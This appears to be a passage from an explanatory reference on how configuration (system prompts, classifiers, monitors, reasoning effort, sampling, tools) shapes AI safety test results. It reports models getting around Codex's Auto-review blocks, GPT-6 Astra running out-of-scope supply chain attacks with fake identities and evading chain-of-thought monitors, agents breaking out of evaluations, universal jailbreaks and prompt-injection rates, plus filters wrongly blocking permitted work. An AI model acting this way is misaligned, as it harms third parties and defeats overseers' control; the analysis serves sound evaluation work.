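Unlike the Astra card's test of the confirmation policy, xAI's cards don't compare results with and without the system prompt. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI says that including its refusal policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" harmful answers, but the table gives results only with safeguards in place. Under those conditions, Grok 4 answered 0% of the harmful requests both through the API and in the consumer product. xAI also credits the system prompt with making Grok 4 less deceptive and less politically biased, but again gives only the final scores, so readers can't tell how large the effect was.

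xAI has a good reason to test with the system prompt in place. For Grok Code Fast 1, the company inserts the same prefix in every evaluation and every production deployment, so its refusal figures include a safeguard that users get. But a score of 0% cannot show how much of the safety comes from the weights and how much from the prefix, which xAI could change at any time.

Anthropic, by contrast, runs its tests on suicide and self-harm without Claude's system prompt. In a post on protecting users' well-being, it explains that this gives a clearer view of the model's "underlying tendencies". The results describe the checkpoint itself, so they stay valid when Anthropic edits the prompt.

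A test without the system prompt cannot detect a repair made in that prompt, such as claude.ai's updated instructions for self-harm conversations. The test would still show the original problem, although claude.ai users would have the repair. People using an app built on the API would have it only if the app builder had written similar instructions. Publishing results both with and without the system prompt would show each group what to expect.

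### Whom a no-prompt result describes

A result from an empty system prompt comes closest to describing an app whose builder wrote no safety instructions and added no filters, perhaps a student's weekend project or a company's internal tool. For those apps, SPLX's score of 11 is more relevant than its score of 57, whatever protection ChatGPT has. On a service like xAI's, where the developer always inserts its own safety prompt, the result describes an app whose builder relied on that prompt alone.

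Even that description is approximate, because most app builders write something in the system prompt, such as the product's name or the tone to use. Instructions like these can affect safety without mentioning it. The prompt about being helpful made Llama 2 somewhat harder to attack than no prompt did, but in Weidener and colleagues' test, DeepSeek R1 refused 15% of the biology requests with no system prompt and none when the prompt called it a helpful biology assistant. A tester who wants to represent a typical careless app builder would do better to use a short product description with no safety rules, and to publish its wording.

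An app builder can write a system prompt that encourages harm, so testing with an empty prompt doesn't cover the worst case. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 obeyed many such prompts. xAI tests for this by placing jailbreaks in the system message, and reports that Grok 4 then answered 1% of harmful requests through the API. For the later Grok 4.1, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 2% for the version that reasons before answering, compared with 7% for the same kind of request without a jailbreak. The jailbreak text may have made the harmful intent easier for the model to recognize.

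## Safety classifiers and other filters around the model

A system prompt changes what the model writes, while a safety classifier controls which requests reach the model or which replies reach the user. Developers, and testers with special access, can therefore switch the classifiers off for a test while keeping the weights and the system prompt the same. Many of the safety figures in system cards, and some of the most alarming results from outside testers, come from tests with the classifiers off.

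### How a classifier handles a request

A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as help with building a weapon. The developer chooses a threshold, and the product acts on any text that scores above it. It may block the text, show a warning or pass the request to a more cautious model.

An input classifier saves computation because a blocked request never reaches the main model, but it has to evaluate the request before the model has written an answer. A question about how a toxin affects the nerves could come from a nursing student or a poisoner, and the answer might be harmless in either case. An output classifier can evaluate the answer itself, but the product must either hold the reply until the classifier finishes or show it as the model writes, in which case the user may see the first lines of a harmful answer before the product cuts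 it off.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for hacking requests that combines two classifiers:

1. A fast topic classifier decides whether a prompt or reply concerns cybersecurity. If it does not, the text passes.
2. Text about cybersecurity goes to a slower reasoning model, which decides where the reply falls in OpenAI's list of cyber threats and blocks it if that part of the list is high-risk.

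The topic classifier saves money because the slower model reads only part of the traffic, but any harmful reply the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model. If, hypothetically, the topic classifier caught 98% of harmful replies and the reasoning model caught 95% of those it received, together they would catch about 93% (0.98 × 0.95), less than either would separately. In return, the monitor blocks a harmless reply only if the topic classifier passes it on and the reasoning model then misjudges it.

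The blocking rules also depend on the user. OpenAI withholds some advanced help, such as large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities, from everyone outside Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for verified security professionals. A tester with an ordinary account tests only the configuration available to people outside the program.

Some filters check a model's actions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands before they run, a process OpenAI calls Auto-review. The second model blocks any command it considers unsafe and tells the main model not to try something similar. The task continues after a block, so the main model can look for a way around it. In an OpenAI test at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a block in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review.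 GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts, so the same filter can protect users less well with one model than with another.

### Missed harm and blocked harmless use

A classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful texts it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but causes more false alarms. A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero.

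Even a low false alarm rate can cause many wrongful blocks, because most text is harmless. Using a sample that resembled ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would be marked as possible violations of its harassment policy. If a classifier with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate screened a million such replies, it would catch about 530 of the 560 harmful ones but also block nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so about 95% of its blocks would be mistakes. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless replies, the same classifier would make 475 correct blocks and 5 wrong ones.

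GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a hate speech test, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policy permits such translations, so marking them as violations was a false alarm. A live filter that made the same mistake would block them.

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Outside advisers told OpenAI that many kinds of authorized vulnerability research on the user's own software, open-source software or a lab should remain available. OpenAI concedes that its monitors may flag valuable defensive work, and offers Trusted Access for Cyber as a remedy. Biologists may face a similar problem, because a filter seems to have blocked many of the harmless protein-design requests that Weidener and colleagues sent to Claude Opus 4.7.

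### When two layers fail on the same requests

The invented example near the start of this reference had a model that gave harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests and a classifier that missed 10% of harmful answers. Multiplying the two gave a combined rate of 2%. The exact rule is:

combined rate = share of requests that get a harmful answer × share of *those answers* that the classifier misses

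Developers may not know the last factor. If they measure the classifier on a separate collection of harmful answers, they get its miss rate on harmful answers in general. That rate can replace the last factor only if the two layers fail independently, meaning that the classifier does no better or worse on the answers that get past the model's safety training.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful requests, and the model gives harmful answers to 200 of them. To test the classifier separately, the tester has a version of the model without safety training answer all 1,000 requests. The classifier misses 100 of those answers, or 10%. The combined rate then depends on where the 100 misses fall:

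| Requests on which the classifier fails (100 in all) | Harmful answers that reach the user | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| None are among the 200 on which the model fails | 0 | 0% |
| 20 are among the 200, as independence implies | 20 | 2% |
| All 100 are among the 200 | 100 | 10% |

If all the misses overlap, the combined rate is 10%, five times the 2% predicted by multiplying the two rates. The classifier alone would also have let through 10%, so in that case the model's safety training adds no protection.

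The general formula gives each request its own probabilities. Let h be the chance that the model answers a request harmfully, and m the chance that the classifier misses a harmful answer to it. Then:

combined rate = average of h × average of m + covariance of h and m

The covariance measures whether h and m tend to be high on the same requests. In the table, it is −0.02 in the top row, 0 in the middle row and 0.08 in the bottom row.

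In practice, the covariance between the two failure rates is probably positive. A developer may train the model and the classifier on similar examples under the same policy, so a way of disguising a harmful request that is new to one is probably new to the other. Attackers increase the overlap by changing their requests until one gets past both.

OpenAI's tests of another monitor suggest how much worse a classifier can perform on unfamiliar cases. This monitor reads the work of coding agents inside OpenAI and rates any misbehavior from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labeled severity 3, it gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of readings. OpenAI then removed most or all of the description of each type of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions and checked whether it still recognized that type. It gave a rating of at least 2 to 95% of severity 3 cases, but a rating of at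 least 3 to fewer than half. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have seen fewer than half of these cases.

Some monitors read the model's chain of thought, so they also depend on what the model writes there. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than its predecessors' did. Telling Astra about such a monitor could make it write much less, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that saw only the chain of thought. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, but a model that hides its misbehavior would raise the monitor's miss rate on the cases it is meant to catch.

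### Figures with and without safeguards

Developers could avoid the independence assumption by running the same attacks with the safeguards off and then on. OpenAI's recent cards contain only partial comparisons of this kind. The harassment estimate for GPT-5.5, for example, covers the model alone. OpenAI expects the rate in the live product to be lower but does not estimate by how much.

OpenAI had experts try to get dangerous biological help from GPT-5.5, and with sustained effort they got the model itself to fail. The classifier identified the relevant high-priority attacks, and the safeguards in the launch version blocked every high-severity jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified.

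However, OpenAI does not say how many jailbreaks there were. If there were ten, a safeguard that misses a quarter of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of blocking all ten. If there were 300, blocking all of them would make a miss rate above 1% unlikely. OpenAI also used these findings to check its safeguards before launch, so the result is better evidence about known attacks than about new ones.

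The Astra card has a full comparison, but for the confirmation policy, which is an instruction to the model and not a classifier. Overall, the policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than Astra. The breakdown by type of harm shows that it also worked unevenly within each model:

| Rate of unintended outcomes in simulated workplaces | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
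|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For Astra, the policy prevented some unauthorized purchases but did not reduce data leaks. A classifier could be just as uneven, so an overall miss rate may not show that it catches nothing in one category.

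Another result in the card may compare models in different configurations. Gray Swan tested the models against hostile instructions planted in web pages, files and other material that an agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI describes the Astra version as "safeguards-enabled" but does not describe the Sol version. If Gray Swan tested Sol without comparable safeguards, some of the gap comes from the safeguards rather than the newer model.

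### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. In its September card, it names only Mythos 5.1 when it compares hacking scores with those of Opus 5.

That makes sense if Fable's safeguards step in during hacking tasks. If a product passes flagged requests to a safer model, as the API for the earlier Fable 5 did, its hacking score partly reflects the safer model's abilities. Suppose the main model solves 70% of a set of challenges, the safer model solves 30%, and the classifier diverts 90% of the requests. The product would then score 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30%, or 34%.

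Results for one model therefore apply to the other only for some purposes. A hacking score for Mythos 5.1 shows roughly what an attacker could do with Fable 5.1 after bypassing its additional safeguards. But a jailbreak test of Fable with its safeguards on would not show how well Mythos resists the same attacks.

OpenAI makes a similar division but, unlike Anthropic, doesn't give the two configurations separate names. Customers in Trusted Access for Cyber can use GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions than ordinary users, so a figure for "GPT-5.5" on hacking requests could apply to either configuration.

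### Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute when it tested o1, has often tested models with their cyber classifiers off. AISI says that, as a trusted testing partner, it can disable these filters to measure a model's underlying abilities, and that its test conditions do not reflect how the public accesses the models.

This is the right configuration for measuring ability, because a filter could make a dangerous model look incapable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an example from December. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra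 and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no human or AI defenders to respond to the attack. A router fault had also given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result does not show that customers can use Astra to break into companies, but it does mean that a request that gets past the classifiers now reaches a model that is better at cyberattacks than Sol, so the same miss rate matters more.

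AISI also studied whether Astra would attack targets it had not been asked to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarizes the results, which AISI published on 28 September. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it difficult hacking tasks in an environment where other models simulated the network and the internet. Astra sometimes carried out supply chain attacks, which compromise software that others rely on, against simulated open-source projects outside the task. It created fake identities to deceive the projects' developers and delivered malicious code.

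Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behavior.

For the released product, the calculation would be:

rate in the product = 29.2% × share of these attacks that every safeguard misses

AISI's test gives only the first number. The safeguards would have to stop about 78% of the attacks to bring Astra down to Sol's unprotected rate of 6.3%, and about 97% to bring it down to 1%. They may well stop that many, but the test provides no evidence either way. It does suggest that Astra depends more on its safeguards than Sol did in situations like this one.

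An attack with many steps gives a filter several chances to stop it. If a filter had an independent 50% chance of catching each of five steps, only about 3% of attacks would get through. But the steps in a real attack are not independent, and some may not look like hacking. AISI saw Astra use fake accounts to post comments arguing against accurate security reviews. A classifier that looks for technical content might let all of those comments through.

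Astra has another layer that may suit such cases better. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a monitor for unauthorized behavior covers all external use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's own monitor has access to the model's chain of thought as well as its actions, so it could detect a deceptive plan behind an innocent-looking comment. However, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

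The instructions made a large difference too. OpenAI had published earlier results from the same AISI evaluation in the Astra card on 3 September:

- When the task did not mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%.
- When the task ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

Astra asked for permission in 81% of runs, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply. Help Net Security's headline, "despite being told not to", describes the rare attacks under explicit instructions better than it describes the 29.2% figure. It is unclear why that figure is so much higher than the 12% in OpenAI's card. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, and the two figures may count different things.

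Astra's reasoning also often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it believed nothing was real, the results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves on real tasks. But models have acted outside their instructions on real systems as well. In July, AISI ran a hacking test with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers off, and its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI later told OpenAI about 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test's scope. OpenAI says two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest involved another developer's models. AISI has since published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply chain attack. None of these incidents involved Astra, but they make the simulation a weaker reason to dismiss its results.

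OpenAI's own test of a similar question ranked the two models the other way around. It gave them extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting target in the surrounding test system, outside the assigned task. Both tests left out the cyber safeguards:

| Test with cyber safeguards off | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: seriously attacked the planted target (maximum reasoning effort) | 55.4% | 0% |
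| AISI: completed a simulated supply chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The classifiers cannot explain this reversal, because neither test used them. The difference more likely comes from the tasks or other settings, such as reasoning effort. OpenAI developed its test after the July attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a similar evaluation. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of the test, but it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks. Astra may have learned to leave test systems alone without learning to avoid outside software projects. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on two planted services is limited evidence about other situations.

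### GPT-5.5 and the safeguards AISI could not recheck

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. The jailbreak got prohibited answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model worked as an agent over many turns. AISI's experts took six hours to develop it.

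A universal jailbreak is the extreme case of layers failing together, because one method defeats all the protections. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the classifier's miss rate does not predict how often someone with that method will succeed, so AISI also reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, that time had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models by December 2025, although AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

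After AISI's test, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. AISI then tried to check the result but could not, because of a configuration fault. OpenAI's account comes from its system card, and AISI's is summarized in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The two agree on the jailbreak and differ on several other details:

| | OpenAI's system card | The Decoder's summary of AISI's findings |
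|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before the updates | Universal jailbreak, six hours | Universal jailbreak, six hours |
| Where the configuration fault was | In the version "provided" | In the "deployed version" |
| Complete takeovers of a simulated company network | 1 in 10 attempts | 2 in 10 attempts |
| Success rate on expert hacking tasks | 66.7% | 71.4% |

The most important question is whether the fault affected the deployed version, because some of the public's protection may then have been faulty too. If it affected only the copy that AISI received, the public version may have worked as OpenAI intended. OpenAI knows its own system best but has a stake in the answer, while The Decoder's wording may be a loose paraphrase. Both descriptions could be true if AISI was testing the deployed version.

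The gaps in the hacking scores are small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-5.4 scores 52.4% on the expert tasks in both accounts. AISI may have run more attempts or tested another checkpoint after OpenAI wrote its card. AISI had received two checkpoints for the hacking tests, one representative of the launch model and one trained or adjusted to refuse less, so its published work on GPT-5.5 covers several configurations under one name.

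Unlike AISI's result, OpenAI's evidence from other outside testers is about the final safeguards. In separate campaigns, experts tried to get serious hacking help from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says that the launch configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak it verified from those campaigns. But OpenAI had used the same campaigns to check and adjust earlier versions of the safeguards, and it does not say whether the launch configuration also blocks AISI's universal jailbreak.

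## Reasoning modes, sampling settings and tools

After choosing a checkpoint, an access route, a system prompt and a set of filters, a tester still has to choose how random the model's answers are, how many tries it gets and which tools it can use. Many recent models can also reason before they answer, and the tester can often lengthen, shorten or switch off that reasoning. These choices don't change the model's weights, but they can change safety test results considerably.

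### Thinking on, shortened and off

A reasoning model can use its chain of thought to identify harmful requests and work out which rule applies. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI argues that reasoning helps its models follow company policy and "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules". But a model can also use its chain of thought to work out a harmful answer in more detail, and unsafe material there may carry over into the reply.

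For *SafeChain* (2025), researchers tested the R1 models, a family of openly available reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran the same models with the usual long chain of thought and with three variations:

- ZeroThink starts the model's output with an empty chain of thought, so the model goes straight to its reply.
- LessThink starts it with a short ready-made thought. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) gives the wording, in which the model tells itself that it can answer "without thinking much".
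- MoreThink makes the model reason for longer.

All three variations were safer than the default mode, and ZeroThink was the safest. The researchers think this is because a model with no chain of thought cannot write an unsafe one and then act on it. They were surprised that MoreThink also helped, and suggested that a longer chain gives the model a chance to reconsider unsafe reasoning. Safety therefore did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of reasoning. A tester who used only the default mode would have reported the least safe of four results for the same weights.

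ZeroThink may force a model into a mode that its developer never trained it for. Alibaba's Qwen-3 models have a built-in switch for reasoning, which *SafeRBench* (2025) uses to compare models of different sizes. Thinking made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, riskier. It made the mid-size models safer, because they refused more often and their unsafe answers were harder to act on. In the largest model, with 235 billion weights, thinking raised the risk again because it made unsafe answers more practical. *SafeRBench* concludes that reasoning improves safety only up to a certain level of capability unless the developer adds more safety training. One reversal in the largest model of one family is weak evidence for a general threshold, and that model also has a different architecture from the smallest.

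*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that thinking has only a limited effect on a reasoning model's safety decisions. If a model's choice to refuse or comply is largely determined before it starts to reason, removing the reasoning should reduce its safety very little. That fits the R1 result, although it does not explain why ZeroThink made the models safer.

The effect of reasoning on safety results probably depends largely on what the developer trained the reasoning to do. OpenAI trains its models to reason through written safety rules, so experiments on R1 and Qwen are weak evidence about GPT-5.5.

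### Two models named GPT-5.5

OpenAI sells two separate models under the GPT-5.5 name. The first, released in April 2026, is the reasoning model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 4 May, the company calls that model GPT-5.5 Thinking to distinguish it from the new, faster one. OpenAI compares each model with its own predecessors, but the two cards share enough tests to set the models side by side:

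| OpenAI's scores (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.979 | 0.934 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.993 | 0.957 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.943 |
| Self-harm | 0.959 | 0.878 |
| Gore | 0.846 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.925 | 0.806 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.941 | 0.810 |
| Simulated mental health conversations | 0.981 | 0.999 |
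| Resistance to prompt injection | 0.963 | 0.992 |

The table omits hate speech because OpenAI merged harassment into that category between the two cards. On self-harm and both kinds of sexual content, Instant gave unsafe answers about three times as often as Thinking. Thinking did worse against prompt injection, failing 3.7% of the time compared with 0.8% for Instant.

OpenAI describes the tests in the same words in both cards but does not state that the prompts are identical. It ran Instant's disallowed-content tests without system-level safeguards. In the live product, it adds a filter against graphic erotic content, and further limits on sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18. Instant's score of 0.806 on sexual content was therefore measured without a filter that OpenAI uses to address that weakness.

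The comparison also doesn't show how thinking affects safety, because the two models have different weights. Despite its name, Instant reasons too; OpenAI deploys it at a low reasoning effort and can run it at "xhigh", a much higher setting.

### Effort levels

OpenAI used that higher setting to assess how dangerous Instant might be. Its scores at xhigh effort made it the first Instant model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, though it still scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking. The rating describes the most OpenAI could get out of the model, while ordinary users receive the low-effort version, so if the rating is wrong, it overstates the danger.

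Testers also cap how much text a model can process in one attempt. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, it allowed up to 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each narrow task and 100 million for each attack on a simulated network. According to OpenAI, performance was still improving when the model reached those limits. AISI's scores are thus a lower bound on the model's abilities, and a tester that allowed fewer tokens would probably have recorded lower scores.

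Reasoning effort can also affect monitoring. OpenAI found that a monitor reading the chain of thought generally detects more when the chain is longer. Long chains are also harder for a model to manipulate. GPT-5.5 followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in only 0.2% of chains that were 50,000 characters long. A monitor that performs well in high-effort tests may therefore perform worse on the short chains from a product that runs at low effort.

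Developers keep adding settings of this kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. A tester would have to run the same safety test in both modes to find out whether the speed affects safety.

### Randomness and repeated tries

A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and then draws one at random. The temperature, T, controls how much the scores matter:

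probability of token i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(z_j ÷ T) over all tokens j

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and that it complies 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the chance that it complies falls to 1.2%, and at temperatures close to zero it practically disappears. At 2, it rises to 25%. A tester who sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable results would record no harmful answers, while one in ten users who made the same request at a temperature of 1 would get one.

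Lowering the temperature pushes each request toward its likelier outcome, so the effect on the overall compliance rate depends on the mix of requests. If a model complied with a request 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would comply every time at zero. A low temperature therefore does not make models safer in general. Wang and colleagues, who compared chat sites with APIs, found that temperature had no significant effect on accuracy in two benchmarks. But accuracy is not the same as refusal, and an average can stay the same while the outcomes of individual requests change.

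Random variation also explains part of the gain from repeated tries. The formula near the start of this reference, 1 − (1 − p)^K, assumes that every try has the same independent chance of success. Published results show much smaller gains:

| Success rate | One try | Several tries | Several tries, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 tries) | 99% |
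| Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical screen | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 tries) | Nearly 100% |
| AISI's expert hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 90.5% (5 tries) | 99.6% |
| AISI's expert hacking tasks, GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 71.4% (5 tries) | 97.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder, the Opus 4.6 figures from the technology news site VentureBeat, and AISI's from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card. The formula overshoots because some attacks work almost every time and others almost never, and a hundred more tries at the second kind add little. Testers therefore have to run the extra tries, because they can't calculate a hundred-try figure from a one-try figure.

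### When GPT-5.5 can stand in for GPT-5.5 Pro

Some products use repeated tries to improve a single answer. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses extra computing in parallel while it answers. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately only where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought this was fine in most cases.

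The separate results that OpenAI published show how much the setting can matter:

- On biochemistry questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro 39.26%. OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30% between models would call for further investigation. Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 is 8 percentage points, well below that limit if the 30% means points, as OpenAI's own comparison implies. As a proportion of the older score, it is 27%, which is close.
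- On questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80% when OpenAI did not count refusals as successes. Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI mentions Pro's score in the text but leaves it out of the chart.
- On professional hacking challenges, OpenAI didn't test Pro because GPT-5.5 had already "saturated" the test, meaning that it had scored too high for the test to measure further gains.

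None of this changed a rating, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High for biological and chemical risks. But Pro passed the expert baseline and its proxy did not. If OpenAI had required stricter safeguards for models that passed that baseline, the proxy's result would have wrongly indicated that Pro didn't need them.

Skipping the saturated hacking test was reasonable, since Pro could hardly have scored higher, but it leaves open whether Pro could solve harder problems. OpenAI partly addressed this by running GPT-5.5 with a large amount of computing power against widely used, well-defended software. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity.

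Parallel attempts should help most where the system can check which attempt succeeded. It can test an exploit by running it, but a wrong answer about a lab procedure can look as good as a right one. That may be why five tries added about 24 points to GPT-5.5's score on AISI's hacking tasks, while the Pro setting added only 7 on biochemistry, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

The refusal tables in the card have no column for Pro, so readers have to rely on the proxy for those figures. How well it works depends on how Pro turns its parallel attempts into one answer, which OpenAI does not describe in the card. Imagine a request that GPT-5.5 answers harmfully 5% of the time, and a Pro version that makes five independent attempts:

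| How the invented Pro version picks its answer | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 5% |
| The most detailed attempt, if harmful attempts are always the most detailed | 23% |
| By majority | 0.1% |

If GPT-5.5 always refuses a request, Pro will presumably refuse it too. GPT-5.5 is the weakest proxy for Pro on requests that get different responses on different tries. OpenAI's main refusal test may contain many of these, because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models did not handle well.

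A proxy is justified when the two products share weights and safeguards and the proxy's score is far from any threshold that would change a decision. In a biochemistry test, one of the few that OpenAI ran on both versions, the Pro setting added 7 points, so a GPT-5.5 score within about 7 points of a threshold would call for a separate test of Pro. For refusals, running even a small sample of the difficult prompts on Pro would show whether the parallel attempts make it safer or less safe.

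### Tools and malicious requests

Tools let a model act as an agent that reads files, runs commands or operates websites over many steps, which gives it more ways to cause harm.

Models can refuse harmful requests less often as agents than in conversation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports Anthropic's test results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model. In chat, with a near-final version of claude.ai's system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it refused 84.3% of malicious requests, which included writing malware. In computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, it refused about 82.6%. The requests differed between the tests, so tools may not account for the whole gap. Even so, a reader who saw only the chat figure would overestimate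 how safely the model performed as an agent in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic ran the same kind of test on its larger Claude Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

### Prompt injection by environment

Agents can also do harm through prompt injection, when they obey instructions hidden in the material they read. Anthropic's 2026 cards report the success rates of these attacks by environment, reasoning mode and whether safeguards were in place. Two secondary accounts describe the effect of reasoning. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a community blog post, covers coding, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, covers computer use.

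| Attack success rate, no added safeguards | Standard mode | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, 1 attempt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, 200 attempts | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding, 200 attempts | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, 1 attempt | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6, computer use, 1 attempt | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Mythos Preview, computer use, 1 attempt | 0.39% | 0.43% |

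Extended thinking generally helped a little. It cut successful attacks by 43% for Opus 4.5 in coding over 200 attempts, but only by 11% to 17% for the two 4.6 models in computer use, and it made no real difference to Mythos Preview. The environment mattered far more. Attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, even with 200 attempts, but about one in five first attempts succeeded in computer use. The summary's figures suggest that thinking made the model slightly less vulnerable, though VentureBeat's description of the second environment as a graphical system "with extended thinking enabled" could suggest the opposite.

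The effect of safeguards also depends on the environment:

| Attack success rate | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use, thinking on, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Sonnet 4.6, browser | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Mythos Preview, browser | 0.68% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, thinking on, 1 attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |

For Opus 4.6, safeguards stopped about nine in ten of the browser attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about a quarter of those in computer use. The two environments also use different counting rules: the browser figures fit counts out of 148 test environments, whereas the computer-use figures are for a fixed number of attempts. Tests can also change between cards. The attack success rate in coding rose from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8, but a stronger attacker may explain some or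 all of the rise, because VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 faced an attacking tool from Gray Swan that adapts to the model. VentureBeat's headline figure for Opus 4.8 in the browser is 31% before safeguards.

Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the true rate could still be about 2%. On a broader Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the model's card.

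Haiku 5.5 followed in October. It resisted adaptive attackers in coding and computer use about as well as Anthropic's frontier models, but it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness there was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security. An overall rate for Haiku would therefore overstate the risk for an app builder who uses it only for coding and understate it for one who lets it operate a desktop.

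### The software that runs the agent

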